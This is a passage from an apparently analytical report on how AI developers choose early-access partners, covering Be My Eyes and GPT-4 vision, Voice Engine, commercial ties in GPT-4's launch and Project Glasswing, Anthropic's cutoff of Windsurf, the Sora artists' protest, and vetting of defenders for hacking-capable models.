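Personal networks still play a part, although the relationships are now more often between organisations. *Asymmetry by Design* suggests that a developer consider giving early access to defenders with whom it already has a strong relationship, and offer them technical help. This is sensible if the developer needs to move quickly, but it favours companies that already do business with AI laboratories. The report also suggests that developers could agree on a standard period, such as 90 days, in which major software makers can use a new tool to search their own systems for vulnerabilities. A software maker could then qualify because of what it makes, even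 if it had no existing relationship with the laboratory.

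## Why did an organisation for blind people get GPT-4's vision first?

Be My Eyes and OpenAI had already been discussing ways to work together for a while when OpenAI invited Be My Eyes to try an upcoming product, according to Tech.eu's *Be My Eyes is collaborating with OpenAI's GPT-4 to improve accessibility*. But Be My Eyes also had half a million blind and low-vision users who needed something like GPT-4's vision every day.

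### From invitation to release

Be My Eyes, a Danish company, launched its app in January 2015. Blind people use it to make free video calls to sighted volunteers, who describe what the phone's camera shows, such as a label or the colour of a shirt. The average call lasts about three minutes.

After OpenAI's invitation, the two companies took five weeks to build GPT-4 into a test version of the app. A few employees started testing it in early February 2023, according to OpenAI's *Be My Eyes*. Be My Eyes publicly announced the new tool on 14 March in *Introducing Be My AI (formerly Virtual Volunteer) for People who are Blind* (2023), and users could join a waiting list in the app from that day. A user takes a photo, gets a description and can then ask questions about it.

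Nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tested Be My AI between March and early August. By September, 16,000 testers were requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day, according to OpenAI's GPT-4V system card. Be My Eyes' *Announcing 'Be My AI,' Soon Available for Hundreds of Thousands* (2023) puts the number of testers at over 19,000. The company began releasing the tool to all its iPhone users on 25 September and to Android users on 4 December.

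OpenAI announced image input for ChatGPT at the same time. HKCERT's *ChatGPT update enables its AI to see, hear, and speak* reported that paying subscribers would get it within two weeks. So the first 200 testers had a head start of about six months, but most of the 16,000 had less than two months.

### What made Be My Eyes suitable

Be My Eyes could reach a large share of the people who needed the tool. In a survey by the American Foundation for the Blind, 193 people answered questions about apps for getting help from sighted people. Of these, 83% used Be My Eyes in daily life, about 66% used Aira, which connects blind people with trained professionals, and 2% used Envision's camera glasses.

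GPT-4 also avoided three problems that sometimes made these users hesitate to call a volunteer. Be My Eyes had found that some didn't want to take a volunteer from someone who might need one more, felt uncomfortable talking to a stranger, or felt less independent when they asked for help.

The volunteers, who numbered 6.3 million in March 2023, made the test safer. If the model couldn't answer a question, the app offered to connect the user to a person. A user who doubted an answer could also call a volunteer to check it. Few other companies could have offered this, and a start-up building the same tool would have had to hire people to help users.

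Google later chose a partner with a similar advantage. In 2025 it began a pilot with Aira to build an AI visual interpreter, combining its models with Aira's real-world data and experience (Danielsen, 2025, *Google and Aira Launch AI Visual Interpreter Pilot Project*). Aira's human interpreters can take over a call at any time, according to Double Tap's *AI with a Human Touch*.

### What the testers found

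Before the launch, Be My Eyes' staff repeatedly tried to make the tool fail. Michael Buckley, the chief executive, told Tech.eu that they hadn't seen it do anything "dramatically wrong or unsafe". He described one mistake, in which the tool identified toasters on a shopping page as slow cookers.

Blind testers ran into worse errors. One got a very confident description of a menu item that didn't exist. For Jonathan Mosen, a blind chief executive in New Zealand, the tool described buttons that his remote control didn't have, according to Deccan Herald's *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces*. He still found the tool extraordinary. In a hotel bathroom, he had used it to learn from a single photo which dispensers held shampoo, conditioner and shower gel.

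Adding testers should have helped find rarer errors. The 16,000 testers each asked for about 1.6 descriptions a day. At that rate, 200 testers would ask for roughly 310 a day in total, and an error that happens once in 10,000 descriptions would turn up about once a month. With 16,000 testers, it would turn up two or three times a day.

This only helps if somebody notices the error, and a blind user often can't. AFB's *GPT-4 Image Recognition* (2024), by a blind user, gives examples from the writer's living room. The model described two folded blankets as a towel and a red storage box, and it nearly always mistook the guide dog's harness for a purse or another leather object. The writer caught these errors because the objects were familiar, but the same descriptions would have sounded plausible in a stranger's house.

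OpenAI reported that the model's errors became noticeably rarer and less serious during the test, and that testers noticed it getting better at reading text, but it didn't give an error rate. The testers' impressions are weak evidence of how many errors remained, because they could only judge the errors they caught. A few sighted people checking a sample of the photos, with the users' permission, would have given a better estimate.

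Be My Eyes warned people not to use the tool for reading prescriptions, checking ingredients for allergens or crossing the street, and never to use it in place of a white cane or guide dog. Be My Eyes' chief technology officer had been bolder at launch, suggesting on OpenAI's page about the partnership that GPT-4 could recognise an object on the ground as a tripping hazard.

### The dispute over faces

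By the summer of 2023, the app had stopped describing people's faces to Mosen. It told him the faces had been obscured for privacy reasons.

The model could recognise some public figures, which worried OpenAI because places such as Illinois and Europe require companies to get people's consent before using their biometric data. Sandhini Agarwal of OpenAI said the model might give the wrong name for someone who was just becoming famous. The company also didn't want it to judge people's gender or emotions from their faces.

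Testers wanted to know what their relatives looked like, what was in photos on social media, and how they looked themselves. Be My Eyes supported them in *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023). It wanted the model to give the kind of basic description a sighted person gets by looking around. It wasn't asking for the model to identify people, which raised difficult legal questions.

OpenAI largely accepted this distinction. A week later, it wrote in the system card that it was designing safeguards so that Be My AI could describe faces without naming anyone. In OpenAI's own tests, the model refused more than 98% of requests to identify a person.

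The testers also influenced the public version of ChatGPT. They had told OpenAI that they valued discussing images that happened to have people in the background, such as when someone appeared on television while they were trying to work out the remote control. In its announcement, reproduced in AI Singapore's *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2024), OpenAI credits Be My Eyes with informing its approach. OpenAI limited what ChatGPT could say about people, but a photo with a person in it could still be useful.

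OpenAI's own staff could easily have missed this problem, since a sighted tester has little reason to ask a model what a face looks like. So this is probably the best evidence that the choice of partner improved the model. It also shows that a partner has little control, since Be My Eyes could argue for its users but meanwhile had to warn them that photos of people might not work at all.

Face descriptions have also caused problems. *Blind users can use AI models as virtual mirrors* describes how Milagros Costabel, a blind journalist, uses Be My Eyes to assess her appearance, and raises the concern that the models learned conventional standards of beauty.

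### What independent studies found

For *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025), Xie, Yu and colleagues interviewed 14 visually impaired people who used Be My AI and analysed 50 of its descriptions, 22 from the participants and 28 from social media and blogs.

People used it to match clothes, check make-up, find dropped earbuds and work out what their dogs were doing. Four of the 14 people had encountered invented details. The tool described an object behind one woman, who looked for it and then asked a sighted person, who said there was nothing there. Another woman knew her home well enough to dismiss the objects the tool described next to her dogs.

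The tool was often accurate but not much help. It could tell a user that a photo was blurry or that a label was out of the frame, but not how to move the camera. It recognised a thermostat on a wall but left out the temperature. Eight participants turned to human helpers when they couldn't get the camera right. One recalled a helper telling her to turn on the lights. She thought an AI would only have said that the room was dark.

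Xie and colleagues recruited active users, mostly through people they already knew, and some of the social media posts came from Be My Eyes. The study did not include people who had tried the tool and given up, so it is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often problems occur.

*Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024) examines how blind people catch errors in AI image descriptions. It draws on interviews with 26 blind users of various image description tools, recruited through the National Federation of the Blind. Participants tried a tool on familiar things first, compared the answers of several apps, used touch and other senses, or asked a sighted person. The tools did badly with complicated page layouts, languages other than English, and objects from other cultures. Some participants wanted the app to say how confident it was, while others thought this would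 only slow them down.

The best numbers come from *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built an app on GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, because commercial apps didn't let them collect usage data. Twenty blind and low-vision people each used it for two weeks in late 2024 and made 551 diary entries in total, which included their photos and conversations. The researchers then checked the app's answers against the photos.

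The app's first description of a photo was usually right, with no invented details in 92% of cases. It did much worse on follow-up questions. Of 549 questions that could be answered from the photo, it got 57% right and 22% wholly or partly wrong, and it declined to answer 11%. Most of the rest were incomplete answers or technical failures.

Questions about text were the most common, and the app had its highest error rate on them. It got 35% wholly or partly wrong, including some about cooking times and doses of medicine. It correctly answered 77% of questions about visual features such as colour.

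Participants rated the app 3.8 out of 5 for trust and 4.1 for satisfaction. They typically gave low ratings when they found out an answer was wrong. One man asked whether his cheese had blue mould on it, and the app said no. He gave it a low trust score because a friend was there to see the mould, but without the friend he might have given it a 5 and eaten the cheese.

People also used the app for medicines and food safety, uses that Be My Eyes warns against. The researchers had told participants not to base critical decisions on the app's answers alone, and participants may well have checked them. Still, a warning offers little protection if reading labels is one of the main things people need help with.

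These error rates don't apply directly to Be My AI, which has its own instructions and may use a different model. The participants were also all experienced users. GPT-4o is well behind the best models of 2026, so the rates are probably lower now.

Live video is harder for AI models than photos. *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (2025) tested ChatGPT's video mode in person with eight blind or low-vision people. According to a summary by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, the mode handled simple questions about still scenes well but failed when people were moving and needed directions. *(Computer) Vision in Action* (2026) reports that voice assistants of this kind still often fail at practical tasks, such as helping somebody find a stain on a blanket.

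A more accurate model won't fix every problem with these assistants. *VIABLE* (2026), a benchmark for them, lists eleven kinds of failure, including misreading text and confusing left and right, but also giving a definite answer about a blurry photo, leaving the user with no idea what to do next, and padding an answer, which makes a blind person listen for longer.

### A real need and a good story

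OpenAI got sympathetic publicity from the partnership. Be My Eyes was one of several organisations it featured when it launched GPT-4, and the app let OpenAI show off image input months before the public could try it. Three days after the launch, The Next Web published *New GPT-4 app can be 'life-changing' for visually-impaired people, say users* (2023). Buckley called the technology "a fantastic development for humanity" and "an enormous commercial opportunity".

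OpenAI might have chosen Be My Eyes to meet the greatest need or to get the best story, and the choice alone doesn't show which mattered more. What OpenAI did afterwards is better evidence, because it went well beyond what publicity required. The test continued for six months after the headlines, and OpenAI published the testers' complaints along with their praise. It also supported Be My Eyes in offering the tool for free.

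The weaker part of the case is that the need didn't belong to Be My Eyes' users alone. Rival services seem to have received GPT-4's vision later:

- **Envision** used GPT-4 in 2023 to answer questions about text that its glasses had scanned, such as a menu or an electricity bill, according to Envision (2023). It announced more detailed descriptions of scenes on 27 December 2023.
- **Seeing AI**, Microsoft's app for blind people, offered GPT-4 descriptions by February 2024, though without follow-up questions, as AFB reported.
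- **Aira** developed its own AI feature with advice from more than 30 users. They can ask a human interpreter to check a description, according to Aira.

It isn't clear whether any of these companies was among the more than 1,000 developers who tested image input for OpenAI in mid-2023. Their users could still download Be My Eyes for free, though until September they would have had to join its waiting list. OpenAI could have divided the first 200 places among two or three services without adding testers, and would also have learned whether Aira's paid interpreters caught errors that Be My Eyes' users missed.

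Be My Eyes in turn had to decide who got access through it. In May 2023 it announced a test with Hilton, Microsoft, Procter & Gamble, Sony and the National Federation of the Blind (*Four Leading Brands and The National Federation of the Blind*, 2023). Hilton gave many testers free hotel stays to try the tool there. Sony wanted to know whether the tool could help blind customers set up their new products. The federation was to give blunt feedback, which it was well placed to do as an organisation of blind people with a reputation of its own.

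The companies joined while only about 200 ordinary users had access. Business customers pay for the service that blind people use for free, which is a reason to let them in early, even if it looks a little like queue-jumping. The test also led to a product. *Be My Eyes Ties OpenAI's GPT-4 Into Its Accessibility Service* reported that Be My Eyes later put the AI into Microsoft's customer service.

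Be My Eyes has since created a foundation to keep such tools free, with initial backing from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Double Tap's *Be My Eyes Surpasses 1 Million Users and Launches Foundation*. Buckley fears a "digital divide" in which people with less money get worse AI, which the foundation could help to prevent through its plan to fund free tools around the world. But OpenAI now supplies Be My Eyes' model and helps to pay for its charitable work, which could make it awkward for Be My Eyes to complain as openly as it did about faces.

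### Voice Engine: a narrower release

OpenAI chose some partners for similar reasons when it tested Voice Engine, a model that can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. It developed the model in late 2022 and began private tests with a small group in late 2023. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) names five of the partners:

| Partner | Use |
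|---|---|
| Lifespan, a non-profit health system | Restoring the voices of patients with speech impairments |
| Livox | Giving people who can't speak a more natural voice in its communication app |
| Dimagi | Training community health workers in languages such as Swahili |
| Age of Learning | Reading aloud and responding to children |
| HeyGen | Translating videos for businesses while keeping the speaker's voice |

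Doctors at Lifespan restored the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour. They used the audio from a video she had recorded for a school project. Few needs seem stronger than hers, or harder to meet with an ordinary synthetic voice. HeyGen's customers, who make videos for purposes such as marketing, had a much weaker claim to early access.

The partners had to get explicit, informed consent from the person whose voice they copied and tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated. They couldn't impersonate anyone without consent or a legal right or let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI also put a hidden watermark in the audio and monitored how partners used the model.

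In March 2024, OpenAI decided not to release Voice Engine widely, and left open whether it ever would. The public had already been able to use the model through ChatGPT's voice mode since September 2023, but only with a few preset voices made from recordings of real people, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research*.

OpenAI had good reason to treat the two tools differently. Be My AI's mistakes mostly hurt people who chose to use it and can be warned. A copied voice can hurt somebody who has never heard of Voice Engine, such as a parent who gets a call from a fraudster using their child's voice. More testing makes an image describer safer to release, but it doesn't make a voice copier less useful to a fraudster.

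Limiting access to Voice Engine made it harder for patients to get, though. Individuals couldn't use it to copy their own voices, so somebody who was losing their speech needed a hospital or company that OpenAI had already approved. OpenAI could have made access easier without a general release by letting any qualified speech clinic apply on the same terms as Lifespan.

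## Do commercial ties decide which businesses go first?

Most businesses that get a model early, like HeyGen, the video company in the Voice Engine test, expect to make money with it rather than help waiting patients. The developer also expects to make money from them. In a few cases, a commercial tie clearly decided who went first. OpenAI promised early models to the start-ups it invested in, and Anthropic withheld its models from a coding company that OpenAI was about to buy. More often, as with Project Glasswing, the tie is easy to find, but it is hard to tell whether it affected the developer's choice.

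### How a business gets in

The most ordinary way for a business to get a model early is through the developer's sales team. Large customers already talk to the developer about what they want to build, so the developer can easily offer them the next model. Morgan Stanley said in March 2023 that it was OpenAI's only wealth-management client with early access to new products.

A business can also get early access through its cloud provider. On 21 October 2026, Google Cloud opened an invitation-only preview of three OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud's Model Garden in Limited Preview* (2026), approved customers could use the models for development and internal testing, but not in products their own customers relied on. Google promised to keep prompts and answers inside each customer's data boundaries and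 not to train models on them. OpenAI expected the models to be generally available within weeks.

This was early access to a new sales channel more than to new models, because OpenAI also sold its models directly and through other clouds. But *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud* (Fried, 2026) reports that customers could pay with money they had already committed to spend with Google. A company with a large unspent Google contract could therefore try OpenAI's models without finding a new budget. Google got to keep business that might have gone to another cloud, even though it was selling a competitor's models next to its own.

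Contracts between large companies can rule out some customers before anyone considers them. Microsoft's exclusive rights limited the distribution of OpenAI's models on other clouds until 27 April 2026, when the two companies announced new terms. Amazon announced a limited preview of the models the next day. Customers who couldn't get them through Amazon before the new terms hadn't failed a test of merit or trustworthiness.

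Some businesses ask for early access. In *Request allowlist access for Gemini 3 preview models in Vertex AI*, a post on Google's developer forum, Deep_Six asked for permission to use two preview models after getting only "not found" errors. Someone replied that preview models worked only through Google's global setting, and Deep_Six had chosen a region in the central United States. It's a small case, but it shows how hard it can be for a customer without an account manager to tell a refusal from a wrong setting.

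Google put security ahead of sales, at least officially, when it announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October 2026. Franzen (2026) reports in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* that only selected cybersecurity defenders in Google's Fairwind Program could use the model at first, while Google collected feedback and adjusted the safeguards. Other businesses had to use its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon. Google opened Carbon to developers, companies, scientists and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

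The wait was 13 days, the same as for Argon, which had followed the same path from 30 September to 13 October. A software company can't do much with a lead that short, except perhaps a security company that sells what the model finds. The commercial value of going first depends heavily on the length of the head start, and head starts were much longer in 2022 and 2023.

### GPT-4's business partners

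When OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, it presented six organisations that had already built something with it: Be My Eyes, Duolingo, Khan Academy, Morgan Stanley, the payments company Stripe and the government of Iceland, which wanted the model to speak better Icelandic. Duolingo announced a more expensive subscription with GPT-4 features the same day, while its competitors could only join a waiting list for the API.

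Stripe had the closest ties to OpenAI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had been Stripe's first chief technology officer, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was an early investor in Stripe. The day after the launch, Stripe announced that it was handling payments for ChatGPT Plus. But Stripe was also a sensible choice because it had strong engineers and a real problem with fraud. Iceland had no such ties but got early access after its president led a delegation to OpenAI in 2022.

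Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, got much more than the launch partners did. It was offering the public a product built on GPT-4 while other companies were still bound to secrecy about the model. Microsoft released a new version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot on 7 February 2023, and five weeks later it confirmed that the chatbot had been running on GPT-4 from the start.

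Microsoft's testing had started even earlier. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tried the model on Bing users in India without waiting for approval from the two companies' joint safety board. Microsoft at first denied this, then confirmed that it had run a small test with an early version, which the board hadn't reviewed beforehand. An ordinary early customer has no search engine to put the model in, and would probably have lost its access for skipping a safety review.

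OpenAI also openly gave early access to companies it had invested in. When it launched the OpenAI Startup Fund in 2021, with Microsoft among the investors, it told start-ups they would get "early access to future OpenAI systems" along with the money. One of the first was Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers and received a $5 million investment led by the fund in November 2022. The law firm Allen & Overy began testing Harvey's software that month, and by February 2023 about 3,500 of its lawyers had asked it some 40,000 questions.

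Harvey got early access through its tie to OpenAI, but it may have earned that tie on merit. Its founders say they wrote to OpenAI in July 2022 after testing GPT-3 on 100 questions about landlords and tenants. Lawyers would have sent 86 of the answers to a client without changes, which was a good reason to give the founders a better model, with or without an investment.

Taking OpenAI's money was one way to get GPT-4 early, but not the only way. Casetext, a legal research company that sold to the same law firms as Harvey, got the model without money from OpenAI's fund, as far as is publicly known. It had GPT-4 by the autumn of 2022 and released an assistant built on it on 1 March 2023, two weeks before OpenAI announced the model. Thomson Reuters agreed to buy Casetext for $650 million that June.

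The OpenAI Startup Fund, which promised early access to OpenAI's models, also had a conflict of interest. Axios reported in February 2024 that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, legally owned the fund, as he had for almost three years. OpenAI replied that the arrangement was temporary and that Altman had no financial interest in the fund. It soon transferred control to someone else.

### Partners that are also investors or suppliers

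Project Glasswing raises this question on a much larger scale. Anthropic named eleven outside launch partners on 7 April 2026, and at least six of them had invested in Anthropic, agreed to invest or supplied it with computing:

| Launch partner | Tie to Anthropic by April 2026 | Reason to choose it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | $8 billion invested; main cloud and training provider | Runs a large share of the world's websites |
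| Google | Investor; supplies chips and cloud computing | Makes Chrome and Android |
| Microsoft | Agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion; sells it computing | Makes Windows |
| Nvidia | Agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion; supplies chips | Makes software that runs most AI systems |
| Broadcom | Supplies chips and finances their rental | Makes network chips and server software |
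| Cisco | Invested in March 2025 | Makes routers and firewalls |

The other five were Apple, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Palo Alto Networks. Some of these also have dealings with Anthropic, so six is a minimum.

Amazon had already invested $8 billion in Anthropic when it agreed in 2026 to invest another $5 billion at once and up to $20 billion later, according to Newsday. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement in which Broadcom rents chips to Anthropic and accepts up to $42 billion of its debt in place of cash. The agreement took effect on 31 March 2026, a week before Glasswing. Depending on Broadcom to that extent gives Anthropic an obvious reason to keep it happy.

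Later deals don't belong on this list. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* that Nvidia, Microsoft and Broadcom bought shares in a $26 billion private sale alongside Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026. That was seven months after Anthropic chose its partners. The sale can't have been a reason for the choice unless the companies were already planning it, though early access may have made Anthropic look like a better investment.

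Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft were at once its investors, customers, distributors and competitors, and called the resulting conflicts "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such deals when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, told Axios that the investments create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

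According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its "strategic business partners" mostly hold shares that carry no vote, so Amazon and Google can't use their 28% to elect directors who would favour them. I doubt this protection matters much for early access, because the big cloud companies' influence comes mainly from selling Anthropic computing and helping to sell its models. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and $121.3 billion with Google, and that 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud marketplaces, which take a fee.

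None of this shows that Anthropic chose its partners for the wrong reasons. Anthropic says it looked for organisations where a successful attack would do the most damage, and most of the companies in the table clearly fit that description. The firms that run much of the world's software are also the ones rich enough to invest billions in an AI company, so we should expect many partners to be investors even if Anthropic ignored the investments when choosing.

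One rough test is whether a program admits its partners' competitors, and Glasswing does fairly well on it. It includes both CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which compete for the same customers. It also includes Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete in cloud computing, and Google competes with Anthropic too. Amazon's stake in Anthropic evidently didn't give it a lead over the other cloud providers.

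The legal scholar Madhavi Singh is less reassured. In ProMarket, a competition-policy publication, she points out that Meta, Oracle and OpenAI were missing from the arrangement and that it was unclear how Anthropic had decided what counted as critical infrastructure. Smaller security firms had to compete with CrowdStrike without the model. She argues that the arrangement could break US antitrust law, either because competitors share information within it or because they jointly shut others out.

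Singh's charge of a joint boycott seems weaker than her point about the criteria. One developer deciding whom to serve is different from forty companies agreeing to exclude a rival, and she gives no evidence that the partners had a say in who joined. In either case, her remedy is reasonable. Companies can ask the US Department of Justice to review a planned collaboration, and it answered medical suppliers quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic. Such a review could check that the partners use the model only to secure their systems, not to improve the products they sell.

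The evidence is much firmer for early access to customisation. When Amazon first invested in Anthropic in 2023, it announced that its cloud customers would get early access to features for customising Anthropic's models. When it announced another $4 billion investment in 2024, it also said its customers would be able to fine-tune each model (train it further on their own data) for a period before anyone else could. So a company had to be an Amazon customer to customise Claude early, and its needs and security played no part in the decision.

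### Windsurf

A commercial tie can also keep a business out. Windsurf made a popular AI coding tool that let programmers choose between models, including Anthropic's Claude. In May 2025, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy the company for about $3 billion. When Anthropic released Claude 4 later that month, Windsurf couldn't offer it directly, though competing tools had it on the first day. In early June, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said Anthropic had also cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to older Claude models, with less than five days' notice.

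Anthropic's spokesman said the company was giving priority to "sustainable partnerships". Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, said at a TechCrunch event, "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." He also said that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to save it for customers who would stay.

Kaplan's answer is fair but incomplete. A company doesn't have to supply its main competitor, and OpenAI could have learned a lot from watching how programmers used Claude inside a tool it owned. But OpenAI hadn't bought Windsurf yet, and the first people to lose out were programmers who had paid Windsurf partly to use Claude. They could still use Claude there with their own API key, but that cost more.

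Later events make it hard to blame the shortage of computing alone. OpenAI's purchase fell through in July. Google hired Mohan and some of his colleagues, and Cognition, another AI coding company, bought the rest of Windsurf. Cognition announced that Windsurf once again had full access to the latest Claude models. OpenAI was no longer the buyer by then, and Anthropic's shortage can't have eased much in those few weeks.

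Anthropic doesn't seem to object to every connection with OpenAI. The coding tool Cursor got Claude 4 on launch day, and the OpenAI Startup Fund had led an early investment in its maker. So did GitHub, which belongs to Microsoft, at that time OpenAI's largest investor. The line Anthropic drew seems to have been at OpenAI owning the customer outright. (Mohan has since ended up on the other side of the gate. As head of Google's coding product Antigravity, he told users in October 2026 that they would have to wait for Carbon while Google expanded access through Fairwind.)

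### Partners who praise the product

Anthropic's launch announcement for Claude 4 quoted praise from Cursor, GitHub and Replit, all of which competed with Windsurf. The three companies must have tried the model before the public could. In this kind of exchange, which is common in the software business, the developer gets a recommendation from a company that buyers know, and the partner gets early access and a mention in the announcement.

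Partners' praise can mislead even when it is honest. A developer can ask ten companies to try a model and quote the three that liked it best. Like invited testers, partners may also hold back criticism to protect their access. The praise may also be about something other than the model. In comments on the Google Cloud preview of OpenAI's models, an executive at Box, which stores companies' files, praised the combination of those models with Google's security. She described what Box "will be able to" offer its customers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI*), so a buyer can't learn from her comments how often GPT-6 Astra gets things wrong.

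Partners who find faults in a model may not be free to show them. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* let customers use a preview only for evaluation and testing, and bar them from disclosing its output to a third party unless Google agrees in writing. A customer bound by these terms can praise the model to a reporter but needs Google's written consent to show the reporter a wrong answer. Google exempts paid previews and a list of its own models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro.

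Some of this caution is reasonable, because previews have bugs and a developer doesn't want the public to judge the finished model by those bugs. The remedy would be to let partners publish their findings after the model's release, when there is no longer an unfinished product to protect.

### The Sora protest

The sharpest complaint came from artists. OpenAI first showed its video generator Sora in February 2024. It gave early access to red teamers and to some visual artists, designers and filmmakers, whose short films it then posted on its website. By November the programme included hundreds of artists, but the public still couldn't use Sora.

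On 26 November 2024, a group of these artists put a working version of Sora on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. Anyone could type a description and get a short video. The page seems to have relied on the testers' own credentials, so the protest was also a security failure. The artists called themselves "PR puppets" and published an open letter to their "corporate AI overlords".

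They wrote that OpenAI had invited them as early testers, red teamers and creative partners, but that they had come to believe their real job was "art washing", or persuading the world that Sora was good for artists. They had two main objections:

- **Unpaid work.** Hundreds of artists were finding bugs, giving feedback and making experimental films for nothing, for a company that investors valued at $150 billion. OpenAI would choose a few of them through a competition and screen their films, which the letter called minimal compensation next to the publicity OpenAI received.
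- **Control over what they shared.** OpenAI had to approve every video before an artist could show it to anyone outside the programme. To the artists, this meant that the programme was more about advertising than about creative work or criticism.

The artists weren't against AI art, and pointed out that OpenAI probably wouldn't have invited them if they had been. They recommended video models that anyone could download and use without permission, and asked OpenAI to be more open and to support artists with more than publicity.

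The page worked for about three hours. OpenAI then suspended Sora for all of its early testers, including those not involved in the protest. A spokesperson said that hundreds of artists had shaped Sora's development and helped choose its features and safeguards. They said taking part was voluntary, "with no obligation to provide feedback or use the tool", and that OpenAI would keep supporting artists with free access, grants and events. According to TechCrunch, the spokesperson also said artists only had to use Sora responsibly and keep confidential details to themselves, but wouldn't say which details were confidential. OpenAI released Sora to paying ChatGPT subscribers on 9 December, less than two weeks later.

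OpenAI's reply is a decent answer on pay, since an artist who can stop at any time and gets months with a tool nobody else has isn't obviously being exploited. But a year earlier, OpenAI had promised to pay members of its Red Teaming Network for project work, and the artists said it had invited them partly as red teamers. It is hard to see why OpenAI should pay a chemist to look for faults but offer a filmmaker a chance at a screening for doing the same.

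OpenAI had a good reason to review videos made with its unreleased video generator before they were published, because the tool could produce a convincing fake of a real event. That reason doesn't apply to videos that are merely bad, such as one in which a dancer grows a third leg, but requiring approval for every video gave OpenAI the power to block those too. I know of no public evidence that OpenAI ever blocked a video for being unflattering, but the public saw only approved videos and couldn't have known if it had.

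### What would prove that a tie decided?

Developers often have commercial ties to their early partners, but there is rarely proof that a tie caused a selection. The clearest proof comes from companies' own statements. OpenAI advertised early access as a benefit of its investment, Amazon announced an exclusive period for its customers along with its own investment, and Kaplan explained why Anthropic wouldn't supply a company that OpenAI was buying. Companies have much less reason to be frank when they have described a programme as a public service.

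Contract terms would settle many of the doubtful cases. If Broadcom's or Google's agreement with Anthropic promised access to new models before release, that company would have got access through its commercial tie, even if there were other reasons to choose it. Anthropic had to publish several of its financing agreements when it listed its shares, but Rijo reports that it blacked out large parts of the commercial ones, including prices and revenue targets. A regulator could read the full versions, as well as the emails in which employees discussed whom to invite.

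Outsiders could learn a good deal from a list of the businesses that a developer rejected. In a hypothetical case, 20 equally suitable companies compete for 10 places, and 5 of the companies are investors in the developer. If the developer chose at random, an average of 2.5 investors would get in, and all five would get in only about 1.6% of the time. If all five did get in, the selection probably wasn't random.

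The weak point of this test is the phrase "equally suitable". Anthropic could answer that Amazon's systems matter more than those of any company it turned down, and it might be right. It would be more useful to compare close rivals, such as two chip makers of similar size, only one of which supplies Anthropic. Outsiders can't do this for Glasswing because Anthropic left more than 40 of its first participants unnamed. A company missing from the launch list, like Oracle, may have been using Mythos Preview all along.

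Changes over time are harder to explain away because the business stays the same while its commercial tie changes. This makes Windsurf a more convincing case than Glasswing, even without Kaplan's remark. Conversely, if a company sold its stake in a developer and kept getting new models as early as before, that would be good evidence that the stake had never been the reason for its early access.

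## How are defenders chosen when a model is good at hacking?

If a model is good at hacking, giving the wrong user early access may let them break into other people's computers. At first, Anthropic tried to prevent this by inviting organisations whose software matters to many people, while OpenAI asked defenders to apply and checked who they were. By October 2026, Anthropic was also taking applications for its strongest models.

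### Why the same ability helps both sides

Defenders and attackers look for software flaws in the same way. They read the code, or have a model read it, to find situations that the programmers didn't plan for. The defender then writes a repair and the attacker writes an exploit, but defenders often write exploits too, to check that a flaw is real.

Developers can't easily leave hacking ability out of a model, because a model that couldn't find flaws would probably be a worse programmer. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's security skill to its general coding skill, since a model that understands complex software well enough to change it can also find the flaws in it.

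It is also hard to tell good requests from bad ones. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone planning to repair a product or to attack it. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes public models that deal with this by blocking most security work, except for people the company has vetted.

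### Project Glasswing: by invitation

Project Glasswing began in April 2026 with eleven named launch partners and more than 40 additional organisations that build or maintain critical software. Its $100 million in usage credits for the model would have come to about $2 million each if the first 50 or so participants had shared them equally. Participants can use the credits to find flaws and draft repairs with the model. Anthropic also promised $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations, which can pay people to review those flaws and repairs, but it set aside 25 times as much for credits.

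On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, based in more than 15 countries. They filled gaps in the first group's coverage of sectors such as power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Many were vendors, whose code other organisations rely on.

Anthropic said a successful attack on any of the new partners' code could be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model.

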